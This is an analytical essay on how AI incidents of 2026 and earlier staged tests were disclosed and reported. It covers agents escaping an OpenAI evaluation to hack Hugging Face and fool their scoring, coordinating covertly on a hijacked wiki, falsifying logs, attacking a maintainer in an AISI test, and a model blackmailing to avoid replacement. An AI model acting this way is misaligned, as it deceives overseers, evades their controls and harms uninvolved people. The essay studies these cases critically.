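The experiments on stealing thunder are better evidence about first impressions than about real crises. Participants read about an organisation, often an invented one, and rate it minutes later. They have lost nothing, and they don't see anyone challenge the company on the news. The groups can also be small. *Should the shady steal thunder* divided 273 Dutch participants among eight versions of a scenario, or about 34 per version. Many experiments in this field use only students, who may react differently from a 70-year-old patient who has received a false bill.

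Van der Bles and colleagues' work does not have most of these weaknesses, since it included a national sample and readers of a real news site. Its results on numbers should apply fairly well to a count of affected patients. They are less relevant to whether the system could do something worse, which people with *The Terminator* in mind are likely to ask.

A developer that announces that its model broke into another company's servers is also telling customers and investors that the model is very capable, whereas a carmaker that announces a brake failure does not make its cars look better. Some listeners will take the developer's announcement as a boast, or as an argument for rules that would burden smaller competitors. Lee's results suggest that a developer suspected of these motives would gain less from speaking first. It could make the announcement sound less like an advertisement by not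 praising the model's abilities and by describing its own mistakes in as much detail as the model's behaviour.

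## How were the AI incidents of 2026 disclosed and received?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The details became public in stages over the next six weeks. OpenAI admitted its part within about a day of discovering it, but did not reveal for another five weeks that its staff had seen warning signs as early as May. Some people compared the news to *The Terminator*, while others thought it was exaggerated or a publicity stunt.

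### The victim speaks first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, described a break-in that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with its public models, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to review recent account activity.

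Hugging Face's disclosure was close to what the CDC recommends for a first statement. It separated what the company knew from what it was still checking, and suggested a precaution that takes only a few minutes. It also said that the company did not know which AI model was behind the break-in.

The notice did contain one guess. Hugging Face wrote that an "attacker" might be using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable one without any. Readers would have pictured criminals or spies, and hardly any would have thought of a developer testing its own model with the safeguards lowered. But because Hugging Face had said that the model was unknown, it had little to correct when the model was identified.

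The notice was mostly technical and did not mention films, but one commenter called it "literally the plot of terminator 2", and another suggested the third film instead. Most of the other comments were more practical. People asked how a small company could defend itself against such an attack and whether they could sign up for notices of future incidents.

### OpenAI's first post

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the cause of the breach, under the title *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The title presented the incident as a problem the two companies were solving together and left out that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The first paragraph was much clearer. Journalists put the cause in their headlines. Axios (2026), for example, ran *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, although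 OpenAI had blamed a combination of models.

OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It said it had deliberately lowered the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, and that the models had gone to extreme lengths to solve the test. It described its findings as preliminary and promised more. It thanked Hugging Face, the victim, but did not apologise, although Hugging Face had apologised to its own users for any disruption.

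The post also invited security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models to improve their defences. This may have been useful to some of them, but it made an admission of failure read partly like an advertisement.

OpenAI wrote in the post that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was accurate but could easily be read to mean that the company caught the break-in itself. OpenAI later explained in its technical report that an alert on 19 July had concerned activity on its own systems. Its staff connected this activity to Hugging Face only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's notice and a week after the break-in had ended.

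### Demands for detail

Specialists wanted to know more. Forlini (2026) reported on 24 July, in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, that neither company had yet given the exact date of the break-in. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the event. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, asked for a transcript of what the models had done. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, posted 13 points to investigate, including whether the models had colluded. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the company was still investigating.

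Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, contributed a friendly quote to OpenAI's first post. Four days later he called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for building defences.

In the last week of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page technical timeline, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post. Forlini (2026) compared the two in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. In the bullets, OpenAI explained that the "even more capable pre-release model" of the first post, which had sounded like an upcoming product, was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the models had got into four accounts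 on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. This added to OpenAI's first statement without contradicting it, since OpenAI had not claimed on 21 July that Hugging Face was the only victim.

Hugging Face also had to correct its text after reports that the agents had got into Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. It revised the text to say that they had reached only an application that one of Modal's customers was running. Forlini noticed that it made the change quietly. OpenAI put dated updates at the top of its post, which makes it easier for returning readers to see what is new.

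On 5 August, OpenAI staff told Black Hat, a computer security conference, that the agents had been leaving one another messages since May, months before the break-in. Fortune (2026) reported this the next day. The information was useful to security specialists, but it was also the most important news for anyone judging OpenAI's conduct, and the company didn't release its full written report until three weeks later. Reuters had already reported part of it in July, citing anonymous sources who described an agent leaving notes for future versions of itself.

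### What the August reports added

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and a long summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Black Hat talk had shown that the agents were misbehaving in May. The new report showed that OpenAI's staff had seen some of it at the time:

- **Late May:** an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
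- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **4–5 July:** the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Responders found that the agents had taken control of it, and repaired it. The leaders in charge did not grasp the significance of the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July.
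- **11–13 July:** the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's summary, published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could". Only "should" is an admission of a mistake, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Fortune both quoted the "could" version.

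OpenAI also acknowledged that it automatically monitored its models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It said that the monitoring system it was running by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved that system with the benefit of hindsight, so the July version might not have done as well. By the end of August, the event looked much more preventable than it had in July, when a reader could have taken it for an accident in what OpenAI called a "highly isolated environment". The hospital case also looked more preventable once the engineers' emails came out. To OpenAI's credit, it published most of the embarrassing facts itself.

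In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found that the reports notably omit the exact instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. Without those instructions, outsiders cannot easily judge how far the agents departed from them.

### How independent was the outside check?

OpenAI had invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. Three researchers, including Greenblatt, who had posted the 13 questions, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

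The investigation changed the public account of why the break-in happened. OpenAI had said in July that the models were after the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but expected the automatic scoring to reject answers obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. This version is more troubling for the public because it involves concealment. METR also found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

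Some agents had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found that they succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Investigators normally rely on logs to establish what an AI system did, so a developer that cites its logs may need to explain how it knows they are complete and accurate.

But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which excluded the earlier events during training, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI had investigated and responded. METR therefore could not check when OpenAI's staff knew about the problem or why they let the tests continue, and the public has little more than OpenAI's account of either. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the terms. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing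 important to METR's conclusions.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes several critics of the arrangement. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared it to a plane crash investigation in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups like METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate. METR largely concedes this. It wrote that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions.

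Being on site helped the investigators. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back and gave them more transcripts. METR wants much deeper access in later cases, including the ability to search training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even then, the developer would still decide whether to let investigators in.

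### "Skynet Day" and the warning shot

The Associated Press article *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) reported that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for 22 July 2026. This was the day after OpenAI's first post and nine days after the break-in ended, so the name marks when people heard the news.

The best argument for the comparison is that the old films got something right about people. Kellman and Bahr point out that in the films, people seeking money or power push a technology until it does things they had not planned. Kellman and Bahr also told readers clearly that Skynet "is not at hand". There was no sign of a machine setting out to destroy humanity. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical timeline, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had run potentially destructive commands only in a mode that simulates them.

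Researchers who had predicted such an event for years made a more serious case for alarm. They had argued that a system trained to reach goals may find ways around the limits people set for it. Most of the earlier evidence came from staged tests, which sceptics could dismiss as artificial, but the break-in at Hugging Face was not staged. In the transcripts, some agents also noted that the attack was outside their task and then carried on, although others refused to take part.

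In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave a personal view that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last one. OpenAI also used the words "warning shot". Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. Nobody knows how far away a takeover is or whether progress towards one would be steady, so this is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and most readers could not tell how much weight to give it.

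### Negligence or a stunt?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, thinks that talk of rogue agents is misleading. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Khlaaf argued that OpenAI had trained models to attack computer systems, given them an impossible task, put them in a badly secured environment and failed to watch them. On this view, describing the agents as scheming makes OpenAI's product look powerful and excuses the company. Khlaaf, who has audited nuclear plants, pointed out that reactors can also run out of control, as at Chernobyl, without anyone concluding that they are intelligent.

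OpenAI's report supports much of this, particularly the missed alerts and the monitors that were not running. Khlaaf goes too far in saying there was no monitoring, because the company's security tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Staff saw the first alert in time and let the test continue, which arguably strengthens the case for negligence.

Negligence explains why nobody stopped the agents better than it explains why they attacked another company. Most software would not attack anyone just because it was poorly contained. The charge of negligence and the warning about future systems can therefore both be correct, and a developer that plans to build more capable models has reason to take both seriously.

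The most dismissive reading was that OpenAI had made up or exaggerated the incident to advertise its models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects several versions of this claim from the social network Bluesky. One user called the news "basically a marketing pitch", since a company that depends on investors was telling everyone how powerful its secret model was. Casey Newton, who wrote the piece and disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called this ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had hacked one of its partners, and the company had not noticed for days.

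Newton acknowledged that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' abilities, but doubted that this could outweigh the damage. Later events support him, since OpenAI paused some of its training and delayed its next model, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena. A stunt also seems unlikely because Hugging Face announced the break-in and reported it to law enforcement before it knew whose models were responsible. Still, people had some reason to be suspicious of OpenAI's first post, which praised the technology and invited readers to apply for access to it.

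### When people don't believe it

Others accepted that the break-in had happened but saw nothing to worry about. One Bluesky user told Newton that the agents had no intentions of their own. Another said they had only copied hacker stories and science fiction from their training data. Newton replied that a company whose data is being stolen has little reason to care whether the agent stealing it is sentient or where it got the idea.

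A few replies to a journalist on one social network don't show how common such views are. But there is better evidence that the news did not cause widespread alarm. National polls barely moved, and most people in the Engagious focus groups had never heard of the break-in. Khlaaf said that cybersecurity experts were among the least alarmed, though many were very critical of OpenAI.

Disbelief can do as much harm as fear. Hugging Face wanted its users to replace their access tokens, and someone who thought the incident was a stunt would have had no reason to do so. A voter who believes AI companies invent their failures is also unlikely to support rules for reporting them.

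Some of the disbelief probably came from a shortage of facts. For the first week, OpenAI's large claims about its models came with few details that anyone could check, so people judged the news by what they already thought of the company. The later reports contained better evidence, including the victim's own records and a missed alert, which a company would not want to invent for publicity. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, recommends separating what the models did, what the surrounding systems allowed, and what Hugging Face confirmed. If OpenAI had organised its first post this way, readers could have doubted its description of the models and still accepted that a break-in had happened.

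### The German wiki

A group of independent researchers, not OpenAI, made the second incident public. They had searched the internet for traces of AI agents after the attack on Hugging Face. On 4 September, they reported that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a largely dormant German website about programming, and used it as a message board. Reuters published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) the same day.

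Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, sets out the timeline. The agents began posting on the site on 24 May, and on 2 June a human moderator noticed what looked like spam and started removing it. In the week from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits. When they found that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages under 3,700 names.

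According to Reuters, OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people told Reuters that some at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* adds that OpenAI had asked to see the researchers' report before publication and been refused, and that it considered the wiki unrelated to the breach.

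The following day OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wikis in this way. Satter reported for Reuters that the company did not explain what it had known or why it had waited. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment and that its own practices needed to expand. It promised a reporting framework, which it published on 16 September.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face incident as a security breach with a victim, and the wiki incident as an example of misalignment like others it had already shared. The distinction is reasonable up to a point, since the agents did far less damage to the wiki. But a volunteer had spent part of June deleting pages without knowing who was creating them. Whatever it called the event, OpenAI could have told the wiki's moderators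 privately and offered to clean up.

OpenAI had also passed up an earlier chance to disclose the wiki incident. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to ask the company whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said it had refused to answer. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when.

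Willison doubts that OpenAI meant to cover up the incident, because the evidence was on public websites. But outsiders did not reveal it until more than ten weeks after the activity peaked, so a company could well have hoped that nobody would. After the story broke, OpenAI faced harder questions about its silence than about the edits, and people had a new reason to wonder what else it had not disclosed.

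### A government tester's own incident

The third incident occurred in July 2026 during a test by AISI, the UK institute that normally checks AI companies. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had given the model internet access and run the test without its cybersecurity safeguards. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm had resulted.

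As well as describing the event, AISI reran the scenario to see what affected the model's behaviour. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. These results rule out the reassuring explanations that the model attacked only because it thought the person was part of the exercise or because it did not recognise that the attack could do harm.

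In the same month, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This is unusually blunt for a company describing its own product. It also focuses attention on the model, whereas Khlaaf would presumably ask why the testers had connected it to the internet. AISI and Anthropic may each have had an interest in how people divided the blame between the test and the model, so it helped that both published an account. But both were involved in the incident, so they are less independent than an investigator with no connection to either.

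### The three disclosures compared

| | Hugging Face breach | German wiki | AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to public account | 3 days from the victim; 8 days from OpenAI | More than 10 weeks after the peak | About 3 months to the full investigation |
| Who gave it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Outside researchers and Reuters, then OpenAI | AISI and Anthropic |
| Outside checking | METR and Redwood Research, within limits set by OpenAI | Researchers using public pages, without OpenAI's records | Two separate accounts, both by organisations involved |
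| How the account changed | More services affected, a different motive, and warning signs since May | More websites found | Published after an investigation rather than in instalments |

How long OpenAI took to disclose the Hugging Face incident depends on when you start counting. It disclosed its role about a day after connecting its models to the break-in. But its staff had first noticed the agents' behaviour in late May, and the company didn't publish that fact until three months later. A rule that counts from when a company "becomes aware" would need to specify what the company must be aware of, and whether one team's knowledge is enough.

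AISI took longer, which gave it time to test explanations before offering one. OpenAI might have avoided revising its account of the agents' motive if it had waited too. Waiting that long is reasonable only if the people affected are told much sooner. A software maintainer dealing with fake accounts needs a private message within hours, and a report in October would be of little use to them.

Outside researchers had limited access in both OpenAI cases. METR could read the agents' reasoning, but only for the period and subjects OpenAI had chosen. The wiki researchers could look wherever they liked, but saw only what the agents had left in public. By 10 September, volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), though nobody had independently confirmed much of it. In most cases,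 the volunteers could not tell which company was running the agents. OpenAI could at least have confirmed whether the agents were its own, but it had acknowledged only the activity on the German wiki.

News outlets and databases also introduced errors. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, dated the events to spring 2024, two years too early. The Jerusalem Post ran the Reuters story under the headline *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*. OpenAI had revealed nothing at that point, so the headline credited it with a disclosure that outsiders had made.

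## Why are staged tests reported as if they were real events?

Some of the best-known stories about rebellious AI began with a test that affected nobody, and one began with no test at all. In the AISI test of July 2026, by contrast, a model's attack reached a real person. Journalists deserve some of the blame they usually get for blurring the difference between staged tests and real events. But the organisations that published the original accounts often made them more dramatic before any journalist did, so these organisations can also do a lot to prevent the confusion.

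### The chatbots that invented a language

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook described in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) how they had taught chatbots to bargain. Two agents divide a few books, hats and balls. Neither knows what the items are worth to the other, and neither scores anything unless they agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then practised bargaining to earn more points. The paper mentions, as a minor detail of the training method, that the agents drifted away from ordinary English when both kept learning during this practice, so the researchers let only one of them learn.

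Facebook repeated the detail in its blog post and added that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". The language consisted of English words in odd patterns, such as "Balls have zero to me to me to me". According to Snopes, the researcher Dhruv Batra explained that an agent might repeat "the" five times to ask for five of something. "Their own language" was reasonable shorthand among engineers, but many other readers would have imagined the bots keeping secrets.

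The story changed as it passed from one outlet to the next. Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) recounts that *The Atlantic* picked out what it called "a buried line" in Facebook's report. In mid-July, Fast Co. Design wrote that the researchers had noticed the new language and "then they stopped it", a line that Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* repeated. Fast Co. Design did explain that they stopped it because Facebook wanted bots that could talk to people, and nothing in the scoring had rewarded the bots for using English.

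By the end of the month, other outlets were giving fear as the reason instead. *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (McKay, 2017) quotes the headline "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". An Australian news programme called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). The timing probably encouraged such coverage, since Elon Musk had warned American state governors about AI on 15 July and, according to a timeline by BOOM, quarrelled publicly with Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg about doomsday scenarios days before the headlines appeared.

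Quick corrections did not stop the story from spreading. McKay debunked it on Monday 31 July, but British newspapers published a wave of similar reports the next day, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017). The Independent told its readers, in brackets, that the researchers had not panicked. Mike Lewis, the research paper's first author, told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down."

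Another result in the paper deserved more attention, because someone worried about AI would have learned more from it than from the invented language. The agents sometimes pretended to want an item worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a concession. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to.

### The drone that killed nobody

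At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that hunted anti-aircraft missiles and needed a human operator's permission to destroy them. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying missiles, so it killed the operator for refusing permission.

The Society's online summary originally attributed this to "one simulated test", and Willison (2023) preserved that wording alongside the later update. The summary appeared under the heading "Is Skynet here already?", according to Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone*. On 1 June, The Guardian (2023) described "a virtual test staged by the US military".

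No test had taken place, even in simulation. The Society updated its summary on 2 June to explain that Hamilton had misspoken and that the drone scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces the correction, in which Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment." Business 2 Community reports that the Air Force and the Society had at first declined to comment.

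The summary of the speech had already left out the word "hypothetical" when journalists began writing about it, so reporters who repeated it accurately still spread a false story. Some headlines also dropped "simulated". Some of the coverage reflected the correction within days. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* corrected the site's earlier story, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023) carries a report from 3 June that traces the confusion to the Society's post. But Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* still had its headline online three years later.

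Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, and the example illustrates how a badly chosen reward could encourage dangerous behaviour. But nobody had observed the outcome, so the example is not evidence of how likely a real drone is to behave this way.

### What the blackmail test measured

Unlike the drone test, the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test really happened. Anthropic reported it in May 2025 in the model's system card, a long document describing a developer's tests of a new model.

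Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it access to emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed it to "consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals". The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

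The 84% blackmail rate that many outlets quoted comes from one version of the scenario, in which the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values. Blackmail was more common when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic gave no figure for that version. It also didn't give the number of runs. If there were 25, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 65% to 94%, while 1,000 runs would narrow the range to about 82% to 86%.

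Repeating the test would not show how often the model blackmails people in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. The 84% blackmail rate is like a crash test result. If 84% of cars leak fuel when engineers drive them into a wall, the engineers learn something about the fuel tank, but not how many cars will leak in normal driving.

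Safety engineers can look up how often real cars crash, but nobody has measured how often an AI office assistant learns both that it is about to be replaced and that the person responsible has a secret, and has no other way to object. Anthropic wrote that extreme acts of this kind were "rare and difficult to elicit" and did not seem to reflect a tendency in ordinary contexts. The 84% is consistent with this because it counts only runs of a scenario built to produce the behaviour.

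The test is still useful evidence. The instructions did not mention blackmail, and Claude Opus 4 resorted to it more often than earlier models had. That comparison depends much less on whether the scenario is realistic, because the earlier models faced artificial conditions too.

### How the invented company disappeared

Early reports generally mentioned the fictional setting, but often below the headline. The title of Nolan (2025), *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, makes the engineer sound real, though the summary beneath it mentions "a fictional test". PC Gamer put the 84% figure in its headline without describing the scenario, then told readers that the number needed context. The same headline mentioned a finding by Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, that the model was more deceptive than any other. Apollo had tested an early version, before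 Anthropic made it less likely to follow harmful instructions.

Other reports confused what the model could do with what it tends to do. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opened by saying that the model could blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use" that ability. This made behaviour in an extreme scenario sound like a general trait. Some coverage also wrongly attributed the model's higher safety rating to the blackmail. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained that the rating was largely due to the risk that the model could help someone make nuclear or biological weapons.

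Later accounts left out even more of the test setting. In February 2026, a clip spread on social media in which Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, discussed such tests at a conference the year before. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI model Claude threatened blackmail and murder under shutdown pressure* reports that McGregor said yes when asked whether Claude was ready to kill someone. A widely shared post presented this as breaking news that McGregor had "just revealed". The model could not have killed anyone in the system card's blackmail test, so McGregor was presumably answering about a different experiment. People watching the clip had no easy way to identify which one.

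Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic's Claude AI model* explained that the results came from controlled, fictional scenarios. But it is hard to correct a clip that is genuine and lacks only its context. By May 2026, GB News' *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* had described the invented victim as the model's "human user" and mentioned the fictional company only in its third paragraph.

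### How much of the exaggeration starts with the publisher?

Medical news has a similar problem. By the time it reaches a newspaper, a result from mice can be presented as a treatment for people, much as a result from an invented company was presented as a threat to a real engineer. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) traced where such changes happen by comparing 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. It counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 later releases.

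The table gives the percentage of news stories that exaggerated, depending on whether the press release had done so.

| Type of exaggeration | 2011: release exaggerated | 2011: release did not | 2014–15: release exaggerated | 2014–15: release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation presented as cause | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal results applied to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |

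Journalists seldom exaggerated causal claims or animal results when the press release had not. The result for advice did not hold up, perhaps because the researchers counted even sensible additions as exaggeration, such as a reminder not to eat too much chocolate. These studies are observational, so they can't prove that the releases caused the errors, since some subjects may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate.

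Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more coverage in either study, though Bratton and colleagues cite Dutch research in which they were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Bratton and colleagues also found that the share of releases that applied animal results to people had fallen from 36% to 21%. Between the two measurements, most of the universities had joined an agreement to mention animal research in their press releases, which may explain the fall. AI developers could similarly commit to mentioning when a test was staged.

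*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which nine press offices sent the researchers 312 releases before publication, and the researchers suggested changes to a random selection. One change was to add an explicit statement about cause, for example that an observational study could not show that wine had caused cancer. The press offices rejected some suggestions, and many of their drafts were already cautious, so the groups were too similar for a sensitive test. Such statements appeared in 15% of news stories about releases where the researchers had suggested one and 10% where they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

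The gap was much wider when Adams and colleagues grouped the releases by their final content. The statement appeared in 20% of stories when the release included it, and in almost none otherwise. This comparison is no longer randomised, but reporters are unlikely to have added such caveats unprompted. Releases with the statement also got at least as much coverage as those without.

Still, four out of five stories left the caveat out. News headlines followed the releases more closely. When a release's headline matched the strength of the evidence, 60% of news headlines did too, compared with 32% when it did not. A developer should therefore say in the headline of its release that the test was staged, because many reporters will drop that fact if it appears only further down.

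### Should developers publish these results?

Critics object that the scenarios are contrived and that publishing them spreads fear or hype. Anthropic partly agrees that they are contrived. In another scenario in the same system card, the model found evidence that its creators would replace it with a model built to serve a Russian mercenary group. Anthropic described this evidence as "stretching the limits of plausibility".

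The suspicion of hype has some basis too. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". A company that designs a test to be memorable should expect people to forget that the blackmail was staged. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) recommends an op-ed in which the computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar criticism of a later "scary-sounding" Anthropic report. In an article on the AI Now Institute website, Khlaaf, who also criticised talk of rogue agents after the Hugging Face break-in, told a reporter that Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI.

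Publishing test transcripts can also affect later models. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from one of the company's experiments, probably because the published transcripts were in its training data. The company says further training largely removed the problem. Developers can filter such transcripts out of training data, so the risk is a reason to publish them carefully rather than keep them secret.

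Defenders of publication argue that withholding the results would hide early evidence. The same system card includes Apollo Research's finding that the early version left hidden notes for future copies of itself. A year later, in the months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for one another. The models came from different companies and the circumstances differed, so the test did not predict the break-in, but it gave anyone running agents a reason to look for hidden messages. Publishing also exposes a company to comparison with less open rivals. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic had released a full safety report when competitors were facing criticism for late or missing ones.

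The case for publishing is stronger, because the critics mostly object to how companies present the results, and companies can present them more carefully without hiding anything.

### What a publisher can control

The first sentence of the disclosure should make clear that the event was staged and that nobody outside the test was affected. The word "test" is not enough, because the break-in at Hugging Face also began in a test. If the hospital agent changes bills for invented patients, its developer could write, "In an exercise with no real patients, our agent changed billing records that we had told it to leave alone." A newspaper that shortens this sentence will probably keep the mention of the exercise.

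The developer should give the denominator with any percentage. "In 42 of 50 runs of one scenario" is only a few words longer than "84% of the time", and the reader then knows what the developer counted. The developer should also report how many other scenarios it tried and what happened in them. Some evidence suggests that reporters pass such details on. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* (2018) cites research in which newspapers more often gave absolute numbers and a study's limitations when the press release had done so.

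Separating capability from tendency takes more care, because the blackmail rate measures neither exactly. Modern chatbots can easily write a threatening email, so the test revealed little about capability. It showed that the model chose to send a threat under particular pressure. The developer can report that, then add what it knows about ordinary use, even if it can say only that it has seen no such case in a stated number of conversations.

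Changing the verbs would probably help less. Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, asks whether it is time to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans neutral articles about AI in either human-like or plainer wording, and the wording made little or no difference to their opinions. After reading warnings about AI's dangers, another 97 people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing.

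Hou and colleagues' results suggest that readers respond more to what an article reports than to its style. If so, telling readers that the engineer was invented should matter more than replacing "threatened" with "generated a threat". But the researchers did not compare a staged event with a real one, and years of reading about AI in human terms could have effects that don't appear in a single session.

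Briefing reporters beforehand is sensible, though less well tested. A developer can give them the exact instructions used in the test, a few complete transcripts and the phone number of someone who ran it. In the drone case, a prompt answer from the Air Force might have stopped the story before it spread. But a briefing may attract more coverage and make the release look like a publicity campaign, so it should include the runs in which nothing alarming happened.

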